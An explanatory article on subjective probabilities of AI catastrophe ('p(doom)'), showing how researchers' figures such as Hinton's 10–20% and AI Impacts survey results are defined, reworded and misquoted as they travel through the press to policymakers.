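# How Subjective Probabilities of AI Catastrophe Travel from Researchers into Policy Debate

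## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

Since about 2023, many people who build or study artificial intelligence have publicly estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually as a percentage. The estimates range from zero to above 99%. Journalists quote them, campaigners collect them and legislators repeat them. Each estimate is a *subjective probability*, a number for how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know. Philosophers and forecasters also call this a *credence*.

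### Degrees of belief and measured frequencies

A person who lends a book to a neighbour might think there is an 80% chance of getting it back by Friday. That number is a judgement based on knowing the neighbour and knowing that the book is short, not on a count of past loans. A friend who knows that the neighbour goes on holiday tomorrow would give a lower number, though neither has necessarily reasoned badly. By contrast, if a library's records show that readers returned 92,000 of the last 100,000 loans on time, then 92% is a measured frequency, and anyone who checks the records will get the same figure.

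Queen Mary University of London's *Frequentist versus Subjective view of Uncertainty* contrasts a fair coin, which anyone can toss many times, with a Martian landing this year, which has no past cases to count. An AI catastrophe, whatever its probability, also has no past cases.

The probabilities people give for AI catastrophe have to follow some rules, though there is some truth in the common objection that they are made up. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, an introduction for sceptics, begins with that objection. Between the wars, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently worked out what it would mean to treat probability as a private degree of belief. As Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* explains, they required only that a person's beliefs cohere, meaning that together they obey the mathematical laws of probability. Someone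 who gives 10% to human extinction from AI and 5% to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity breaks those laws, because extinction would also kill at least a tenth of humanity.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter goes further in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, arguing that nearly every probability in practical use is a judgement of this kind. When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, there is no true value that an instrument could measure, because it will either rain or not. If Spiegelhalter is right, weather forecasts are subjective just as estimates of AI catastrophe are. But a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can see how accurate they were, which isn't possible for someone forecasting human extinction.

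### The term p(doom)

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's subjective probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. The term comes from the notation P(X) for the probability of X, and it has no agreed definition. The earliest known use seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and, increasingly, AI risk. Tyler used it to mean the probability that the world would end from any cause. He wondered why people had overestimated it so consistently, and suggested that doom sells.

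For more than a decade, p(doom) was shorthand, and partly a dark joke, among LessWrong's readers and some AI researchers. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI extinction, dislikes the term, though many people assume he invented it. He had spent two decades asking people to stop trading made-up dates for advanced AI at parties, and they began trading p(doom) instead. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most honoured scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly of the risks. In 2025, Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* described p(doom) as a serious metric among researchers, policymakers and industry leaders. A burst of press coverage brought it to a mass audience in September 2026.

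People mean different things by "doom". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses the term for *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This would include a world in which everyone survives but AI systems rule permanently. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for the news site Axios, that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Still others mean mass death.

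Isaac King collected more variants in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024). The figure might be the probability that AI kills everyone within ten years, or within two hundred, or soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), or soon after someone builds superintelligence, which would far surpass people. King adds that some people include nuclear war and climate change. A commenter under the post imagines a conversation in which Alice gives her p(doom) as 90%, meaning that humanity loses control, and Bob gives his as 5%, meaning that everyone dies. Bob also thinks loss of control is very likely, but he finds it acceptable. Despite the gap between their numbers, he and Alice hardly disagree about the facts. They disagree about whether loss of control is acceptable, which the numbers don't show.

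### The six parts of a complete estimate

A listener can interpret a probability only with some further information. Here is an invented example. In December 2026 a researcher, Maria Lind, states a probability of 10%, and supplies all of it:

1. The *event definition*, the exact outcome that the probability is about: AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity.
2. The *time horizon*, the date or period by which the event must happen for the estimate to come true: by the end of 2050.
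3. The *condition*, an assumption under which the estimate holds: no major government restricts AI development before then.
4. Whose judgement it is: Lind's own, and neither her employer's nor her field's.
5. What it rests on: published arguments and her experience of testing AI models, with no past cases to count.
6. How firm it is: a month of further study could move her to 2% or to 30%.

Now keep five of these fixed and change the other.

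Suppose a newspaper reports Lind's 10% as the probability of extinction. Extinction is only one of the ways a tenth of humanity could die, so her probability for it can't be above 10%, and if she thinks one such disaster in five would kill everyone, it is 2%. Existential catastrophe only partly overlaps with the event she estimated, so her 10% puts no limit on the probability she might give it. Her figure includes a plague that kills a billion people but isn't existential because the world recovers. It excludes a permanent AI takeover in which nobody dies, though that would be existential. Even the phrase "10% of humanity" is ambiguous without a verb. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it *affects* roughly a tenth of the world's people and recovery remains possible, and they include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies. That threshold is far easier to reach than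 the death of a tenth of humanity.

The time horizon can matter as much. If Lind thought the danger was the same in every year, her 10% over 24 years would imply a probability of 1 − 0.9^(n/24) over n years, or about 4% over a decade and 36% over a century. An even spread is a crude assumption for AI, because a forecaster may well expect nearly all the danger to fall within a few years after some breakthrough. Moving the deadline from 2050 to 2036 could then barely change the figure or remove most of it, depending on when those years fall.

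Dropping the condition turns an estimate for one possible future into an estimate of the overall risk. Suppose Lind sees a 50% chance that governments will restrict AI, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if they do and 10% if they don't. Her overall estimate is then half of 2% plus half of 10%, or 6%. Anyone who quotes her 10% figure accurately but omits the condition overstates her overall estimate by two thirds.

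The meaning of a stated probability also depends on who holds it. If the median answer in a survey of researchers were 10%, half of them would have answered 10% or less, and perhaps hardly any would hold the view that a headline attributed to "experts". One person can also hold two figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence, quotes Hinton in 2024 as putting the risk above 50%. Scribner gives Hinton's figure as 10–20%. The higher figure is his independent impression, and the lower is his estimate after allowing for the opinions of others.

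Lind might have reached 10% by multiplying three estimates: a 50% chance that sufficiently capable AI exists in time, a 40% chance that it then pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a 50% chance that this ends in mass death. A critic could dispute any of the three. If she relied on intuition instead, the critic would have no separate estimates to dispute, though the number would be the same. Grey and Segerie point out that no standard method exists, and that each person weighs factors such as the difficulty of controlling AI and the competence of governments differently. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

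Firmness is the part speakers most easily leave out, because 10% sounds complete without it. If Lind had said that further study would keep her estimate between 8% and 12%, she would have been claiming to know much more about the subject.

### Likelihood, confidence and two kinds of uncertainty

*Likelihood* is how probable a person judges an outcome to be. *Confidence* is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. Astronomers who have tracked an asteroid for decades can have high confidence that the likelihood of a collision is tiny, although in ordinary speech a "confident" forecast often just means one with a high number in it. Spiegelhalter's example in Scientific American is a coin. He would say 50–50 for a coin that he had examined carefully and that bounced off a hard floor, and also for one that a shady character produced and turned over a few times, but he has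 much better grounds for the first judgement.

Lind's 10% differs from that of an engineer who has watched 50 of 500 rocket launches fail and gives a 10% chance that the next one will. One more launch will barely shift the engineer's figure, while one good argument might halve or double Lind's. Because a probability already takes ignorance into account, the two figures call for the same answer to a single bet that must be accepted or refused today. They call for different answers once waiting or further research is an option, because research can change Lind's number a great deal. To an outsider, though, the two figures sound alike. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears something closer to the failure rate of an aircraft.

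*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric uncertainty* from chance variation. Before a coin toss, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the uncertainty is only epistemic, yet most people still put the odds of heads at 50–50.

Both kinds of uncertainty can lie behind a p(doom). One person might think that controlling very capable AI is either quite feasible or hopeless, and put 10% on hopeless. Another might also say 10%, but think the outcome is a matter of chance, like the roll of a ten-sided die. Research could in principle settle whether control is hopeless, but it could not predict the outcome of the roll. A commenter on the LessWrong post *taboo p doom* noticed that the term invites this confusion, because it can mean either the probability that disaster happens or the probability that disaster is already inevitable.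 Much of the disagreement between experts looks epistemic. The questions that King lists as decisive have answers that nobody yet knows. They include whether today's kind of language model can lead to AGI at all and whether superintelligence will be hard to align with human aims.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

*Calibrated language* is a fixed list of words, each tied to a stated probability range. According to Scientific American, a British intelligence analyst who writes "likely" should mean a 55% to 75% chance. The list makes the analyst's meaning clear but does not show whether the estimate is correct.

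A *well-calibrated forecaster* is someone whose 10% forecasts come true about 10% of the time, whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, and so on. Calibration depends on the forecaster's record, so an analyst who uses "likely" strictly by the list may still be badly calibrated. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* makes the general point that one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another that gives higher probabilities to everything true and lower ones to everything false.

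*Superforecasters* are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within months or a few years. Their estimates of AI catastrophe therefore deserve some attention, but their record does not show how far their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

### The usual route to a lawmaker

A figure usually starts as a remark in a post, interview or podcast, or as an answer in a survey. The speaker or the survey's organisers publish it with varying amounts of context. Reporters then quote it, often alongside other people's figures, and campaigners collect the figures from the press. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, ranks named people's p(doom) values alongside the risks of one trigger pull in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumping and a shark attack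 in a given year. These physical risks each cover a stated period or number of attempts, but most of the p(doom) values come with neither, and with no definition of doom. A witness or staff member then takes a figure from campaigners or the press into a hearing, a letter or the case for a bill. A researcher who testifies in person can skip most of these stages.

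## Tracing a quoted figure to its source

By the time a figure reaches a briefing, it has usually passed through several hands. In June 2026, for instance, Fortune (2026) described Geoffrey Hinton as believing that there is a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. That sentence has a number, an event and a horizon, which is more than most, but it doesn't tell the reader when Hinton said this or in what words. Anyone who wants to repeat the claim can check it in six steps:

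1. Find the earliest statement of the figure, ideally in a recording or a full transcript.
2. Copy the speaker's exact words, together with the question that prompted them.
3. Fill in the six parts of a complete estimate: event, horizon, condition, whose judgement it is, what it rests on and how firm it is.
4. Write "not stated" against every part the speaker left out, even if a reporter has supplied it.
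5. Look for later statements by the same person, and date each one.
6. Compare the version in the article or briefing with this record.

### Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%

The 30-year version goes back to December 2024, when Hinton appeared on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the interviewer asked whether his views on a potential AI apocalypse had changed, and he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." Asked whether the odds had gone up, he began, "If anything." NDTV reported this as a 10% to 20% chance of extinction over three decades, but neither extinction nor the three decades appears in the quotes. NDTV also called the figure an increase on his earlier 10%. The top of the range had risen, though Hinton said his view hadn't really changed.

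Hinton had already given this range in June 2024, alongside his independent impression of more than 50%, in a question-and-answer session with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. He may have given it even earlier, because Elon Musk attributed roughly the same range to him in March 2024.

The event in the December 2024 statement is an "apocalypse" in the question and extinction in the report. Only the report gives the time horizon, which is 30 years. No condition is stated. The judgement is Hinton's, but if he was still using the range as he had in June, it is his view after deferring to others. He supported it with a general argument, that people have never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves, and did not say how firm the figure was.

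Hinton was later clearer about how firm his estimate was. In April 2025 he told CBS that he agreed with Musk on a 10–20% chance of AI taking over, and, as Fortune reported, he called this a wild guess. The event had changed from extinction to takeover, which is different because an engineered virus could kill everyone without any takeover. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* has the new event in its headline, and the technology site TechSpot also reported a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans. Hinton might think the two events equally likely, but it seems more plausible that he was using one rough number for a general danger.

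An interview with Hinton at a United Nations conference in July 2025 shows how much an interviewer can contribute to a quoted figure. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the journalist Nicholas Thompson says that, going by Hinton's public comments, Hinton gives "something catastrophic happening to humanity" a probability of roughly 20% over two decades, and asks if that is correct. "More or less, yes," says Hinton, who adds that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". Thompson then asks about the odds of a tiger eating its owner, a metaphor Hinton had introduced. Within a few lines they are discussing a 20% chance that the tiger devours "all of us", so the same figure is now attached to everyone's death instead of a catastrophe.

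The same web page opens with a summary in which Hinton estimates a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. The summary leaves out both Thompson's part in the figure and the remark about gut feelings, which reappears only in the longer report further down. The transcript runs some of Thompson's questions together with Hinton's answers under Hinton's name, so someone copying from it could easily attribute Thompson's words to Hinton.

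On 9 September 2026 Hinton discussed the risk again on the BBC's *Newsnight*. The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as suggesting that 10% was "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A fuller account on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), which drew on Business Insider, reports that Hinton also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. He used to think such a disaster might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or fewer.

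That shorter horizon matters more than any change in the number. If the risk is the same every year, 10% within ten years means about three times the annual risk of 10% within thirty. A newspaper reader who saw only the percentages would conclude that Hinton's view had barely changed since 2024.

Hinton's public statements about the risk became less consistent in October. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the 10–20% figure was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton answered that he had not been predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. On this account, the figure is closer to a warning than a forecast. The headline of a later interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), quotes him as saying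 that he is not a doomer and that there is "a 1% chance it will destroy us".

Six weeks earlier, Hinton had called 1% silly. The Spanish headline, in El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (2026), also has 1%, so the English edition did not drop a zero. But Hinton presumably spoke in English, and the English headline may be a translation back from the Spanish. He may also have changed his mind or been answering a narrower question. The headline alone can't settle this, so the 1% should be marked as unverified until someone checks it against a recording.

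| Date | Figure | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Above 50%; 10–20% after allowing for others' views | "The existential threat" | Not stated |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction, in the reporter's words | 30 years, in the reporter's words |
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control | Not stated |
| July 2025 | About 20% | "Something catastrophic", then everyone's death | 20 years, in the interviewer's words |
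| September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Ten years or less |
| October 2026 | 1%, in a headline | AI "will destroy us" | Not stated |

The most widely circulated version of Hinton's estimate is a 10–20% chance of extinction, but the time horizon and condition vary by writer. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) made it conditional on superintelligence being developed and gave no horizon. In September, Axios gave neither a condition nor a horizon. In October, Constantin gave the horizon as "the coming decades". All three omit Hinton's own higher figure and his repeated statements that he is guessing.

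The June 2026 sentence in Fortune therefore fails the comparison, though not badly. Hinton gave that range, and reporters attached 30 years to it at the time. But the statement was by then 18 months old, and he had since accepted a figure with a 20-year horizon. In a briefing written today, it would be safer to write that in September 2026 Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone "not unreasonable", while saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. That sentence would need a note about the 1% headline.

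### Dario Amodei and Elon Musk

People cite two figures from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In a podcast interview in October 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, counting misuse by people and governments as well as failures of the AI itself. In September 2025, he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He gave no deadline for either figure, and neither is a probability of extinction, although both regularly appear beside figures that are. It isn't clear that Amodei became more worried between 2023 and 2025, because 25% was already the top of his range and the second description is looser than the first.

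Musk puts the chance that AI ends humanity at 10–20%, again with no date attached, and some lists raise the upper end to 30%. When he gave the figure at a conference in March 2024, he said he probably agreed with Hinton. Thirteen months later, Hinton told CBS that he agreed with Musk. Because each cited the other, their estimates are not independent and should count for little more than one.

Axios put all three men in one short passage, with Hinton at 10–20%, Musk "as high as 20%" and Amodei at 25%. Amodei's figure is the highest, but it only sets a ceiling on his probability of extinction, which could be the lowest of the three. Hinton's rank would depend on which of his own figures was used. His personal view of 2024 would put him first by a wide margin, and the October headline would probably put him last. The missing time horizons make the figures even harder to compare, since one man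 may have had the next decade in mind and another the next century.

### Public lists of p(doom) values

Many quotations come from lists, which save writers from having to find the original. PauseAI keeps one, and the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another, which reprints what each person said, with the year. A third, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. It groups people by whether they think outside control of AI can work, and marks those who build or fund the systems. It includes a warning that conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary, so readers should compare the estimates with caution. However, its chart encourages such comparisons by placing everyone on a single scale from 0% to 100%.

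A public online table lists 39 people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, with columns for the name, figure and date, and some details in footnotes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reprints the exact words behind several of the entries, so readers can check them.

The table lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at "c. 5–50%" with a date of May 2025. Legg gave the answer in May 2011, and the table's date seems to be when somebody looked up the page. The interviewer had asked about human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", which Legg took to mean within a year of roughly human-level AI. He answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The table makes his answer look recent and leaves out that he said he didn't know.

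The table lists Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, at 50%. In 2023 he published several probabilities, including a 46% chance that humanity will have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20% chance that most humans will die in that period. The table rounds the 46% up to 50%. A footnote explains what the 46% refers to and includes the 20% figure, but describes the 20% as the probability of human extinction. Christiano wrote "most humans die", which also includes outcomes where some people survive.

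The table lists 10–90% for both Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, formerly of the funder Open Philanthropy, but the two entries come from different kinds of statement. Leike's interviewer, after admitting to not having spent much time on the question, guessed more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike replied that he would probably give that range too. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, in a scenario where powerful AI arrives soon. He was describing which estimates he considered overconfident, rather than giving his own.

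Yoshua Bengio's entry matches its source more closely. It lists 20%, dated July 2023, and he did say he had arrived at "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". The footnote gives some of the estimates behind that figure, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that either AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. The product of those two is more than 25%, so some other consideration must have lowered the figure.

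A list of quotations preserves much more than a table does, but the choice of what to quote still matters. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prints Hinton's "more than 50 percent", labelled as his personal estimate, but omits the lower figure from the same session. The book also includes 20% from Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who gave that figure "off the top of my head" when asked how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. Her answer isn't a probability of extinction, or of any other event on the list, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might or might not kill her.

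The page itself criticizes single figures. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. Those views have very different implications for a legislator, but they appear as the same number in a table.

The lists are still useful because the links in a good one are often the quickest way to find the original, which is where the quotation should come from.

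### Signs of a bad citation

A missing date is the easiest fault to spot. "Hinton puts the risk at 10–20%" could refer to any of several statements since 2024, and a 30-year horizon means little without a start date. Failing to specify the event is just as serious. If an article reports only that somebody's p(doom) is 25%, or that there is a 25% chance of "catastrophe", the writer may never have seen the original statement.

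A citation to a list is also a warning sign, even when the number is right, because the date may be wrong. The online table dates Amodei's range of 10–25% to September 2025, but he gave that range in 2023. September 2025 is the date of the Axios interview.

The worst sign is one person's figure being credited to several people. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Phoenix credited Coxon with the estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, although it came from a colleague, Evan Hubinger. The same article reported that Hinton broadly agreed, so a reader could have counted Hubinger's number as the view of both Coxon and Hinton. Researchers also misattribute figures to each other. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies corrects Hinton for saying in a video that Eliezer Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of the danger, and calls that "an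 insane degree of confidence".

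## Checking how a survey question shaped its answer

A survey figure combines many people's answers, so a reader can't trace it back to a single statement and needs to see the question instead, which newspapers seldom print. Before quoting a survey, a reader needs to know whom the organisers asked, how many people answered that particular question, its exact wording, the form the answers had to take, and whether the published figure is a mean or a median. Surveys about AI risk have had problems with each of these.

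### Four questions in one survey

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people took. All of them had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. People still quote their answers, though they are now three years old. The survey is useful for studying the effects of wording because the organisers asked nearly the same question in several ways.

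Nearly everyone answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

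| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control: human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year: AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Outcomes: the long-run effect is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

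Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe in general, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The same gap had appeared a year earlier. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested that it might be noise, or might come from the representativeness heuristic, which here means finding a specific story more believable than the broader category that contains it. Noise became a weaker explanation in 2023, when the gap returned with several times as many answers. Naming a mechanism seems to have raised people's estimates.

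The outcomes question has the lowest mean, although it assumes that very capable AI gets built, which should raise the risk. The answer format may be responsible. Someone who wanted to put 60% on disaster had to divide the remaining 40% among four other boxes, which reminded them of the alternatives. The 100-year limit made no difference to the median. Either researchers expected most of the danger to fall within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

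None of the four questions is about extinction alone. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Katja Grace (2025), who has led every round, explains that the organisers deliberately included outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. She concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence that the fraction is low. The very common statement that "researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" is therefore a misquotation.

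### Means, medians and the press

The mean answer to the general question was more than three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Five people who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% have the same median (5%) and mean (16.2%) as the 1,321 researchers. If the highest answer were 99% instead of 60%, the median would still be 5%, because it is the middle answer, but the mean would rise to 24%.

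A writer can use either the mean or the median, provided it is labeled correctly. IFLScience reported that the "mean prediction" was 5%, which is the median. Grey and Segerie quote 14.4% from the 100-year question and correctly call it the mean, but they describe it as "extinction risk" and leave out disempowerment. Both figures can summarize the same 655 people's answers to the same question, but a legislator who saw 5% in one briefing and 14.4% in another might conclude that researchers had become nearly three times as worried.

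Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* combined the number from one survey question with the event from another. It reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the median answer to the question about losing control was 10%. Readers can also mistake a median of 5% for the share of researchers who expect an extremely bad outcome, an error that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out.

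Grace and colleagues write that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance", but their chart counts respondents who gave 10% or higher. The chart must be right, because if the median answer on loss of control was 10%, at most half of the respondents can have gone above 10%, not 51.4%. The difference matters because people like round numbers, so many respondents presumably answered exactly 10%. IFLScience repeated the sentence, and it remains in the peer-reviewed version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025.

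### The 2022 survey in The New York Times

The best-known use of an AI Impacts survey is probably in a March 2023 New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had given it a 10% chance of crashing. They then wrote that a 2022 survey had questioned over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI systems.

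The essay links to the results page from AI Impacts. The organisers wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, some only in part. That explains "over 700". But only "a subset" of respondents received each extinction question, and the page doesn't give the number.

Grace and colleagues report the 2022 numbers in their paper on the 2023 round. In 2022, 149 people answered the general question, with a median of 5%, and 162 answered the question about loss of control, with a median of 10%. A median of 10% means that half of the answers were 10% or higher, so the essay's claim seems to be based on the answers of those 162 people. They were about a fifth of the survey's respondents and under 4% of the researchers invited.

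Harari and colleagues also left out the part about losing control. Their description, extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems", is closer to the general question, but fewer than half of the 149 people who answered that question gave 10% or more. The only other possible source is the outcomes question, where 48% of 559 respondents gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome, but that question doesn't mention disempowerment, which the essay does.

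The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the 162 people who answered this one should resemble the other respondents, and the small sample mainly reduces precision. For a share of about one half, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/162), or roughly plus or minus 8 percentage points. With 738 answers it would have been about 4. The result was similar in 2023, when 661 people answered the same question and 51% gave 10% or more.

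So "half" was a fair report of one question, and the essay kept the disempowerment clause that later headlines dropped. Its description of the respondents is harder to defend. They had published conference papers, and some may have worked at leading AI companies, but AI Impacts did not select them for that. The comparison with the engineers who built the plane depends on that description. A more accurate, though less memorable, sentence would have said that half of the 162 machine-learning researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that people will fail to control advanced AI and that this will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

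### Who answers

A margin of error accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for the effect of people who never replied. In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them came from a "doomer" perspective, and that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. The second objection applies to the outcomes question, but the other three questions don't make that assumption, and their medians were at least as high.

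Dietterich also complained that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis. Grace doesn't really dispute this. She writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that experts give inconsistent answers when the wording changes. She defends the survey by arguing that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that even rough guesses from thousands of researchers show this is false. That seems right, and it is a reason to take the concern seriously, but it doesn't support distinguishing between 5% and 10%.

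Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. His objection is hard to answer, because the question that did name a mechanism had the higher median answer.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Nobody knows how researchers who publish there would have answered. Mitchell also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had, which would make the sample younger. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes.

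The most serious worry is that people who already fear AI are keener to fill in a survey about it. Grace has several replies:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents, which gave people with no strong views a reason to take part.
- About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have walked out when extinction came up.
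- Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.
- Among people who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was still 5%.

The last of these is the strongest, and makes it very unlikely that a group of alarmed volunteers produced the 5%. It can't rule out every kind of bias, as Grace acknowledges. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with first degrees from Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would pull the result down.

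Some critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replied that funding for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it goes to respondents in order to reduce bias. The results of the 2024 round might have helped settle some of this, but they appear to be unpublished. Grace wrote in October 2025 that they were coming soon, and the same words were still on her page in June 2026.

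Asking a different group can change the result far more than any of these biases plausibly could. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University adapted the general question for their audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to come to an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of the gap. But the organisers had also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development, offered bands instead of a blank for a number, and asked more than two years after the researchers were surveyed.

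In a February 2026 survey, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential security gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. They had thought about the question more than almost anyone, and most of them would have chosen other work if they had thought the risk negligible. Both facts should accompany the 25% figure, but they would be left out of a headline that attributed it to "AI experts".

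### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest effect of question design on record comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022. When people with college degrees gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. Others had to answer in the form "1 in X", and their median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second. Both questions were about extinction from any cause, so neither answer is a p(doom), but there is no obvious reason why the answer format wouldn't also affect answers to a question about AI alone.

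Grace explains in her *FAQ* that the organisers also showed the "1 in X" group some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples. Someone who has just read about lightning may decide that extinction is even less likely, whatever form the answer takes.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), readers disagreed about whether the format or the examples had affected the answers. One thought the format alone would affect them, because people see odds in connection with lotteries, and percentages in connection with things like elections, where the chances are usually between 5% and 95%. Another suspected the examples, and proposed showing one group rare events as percentages and another group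 common events as odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. This test would separate the two explanations much better than the original design does.

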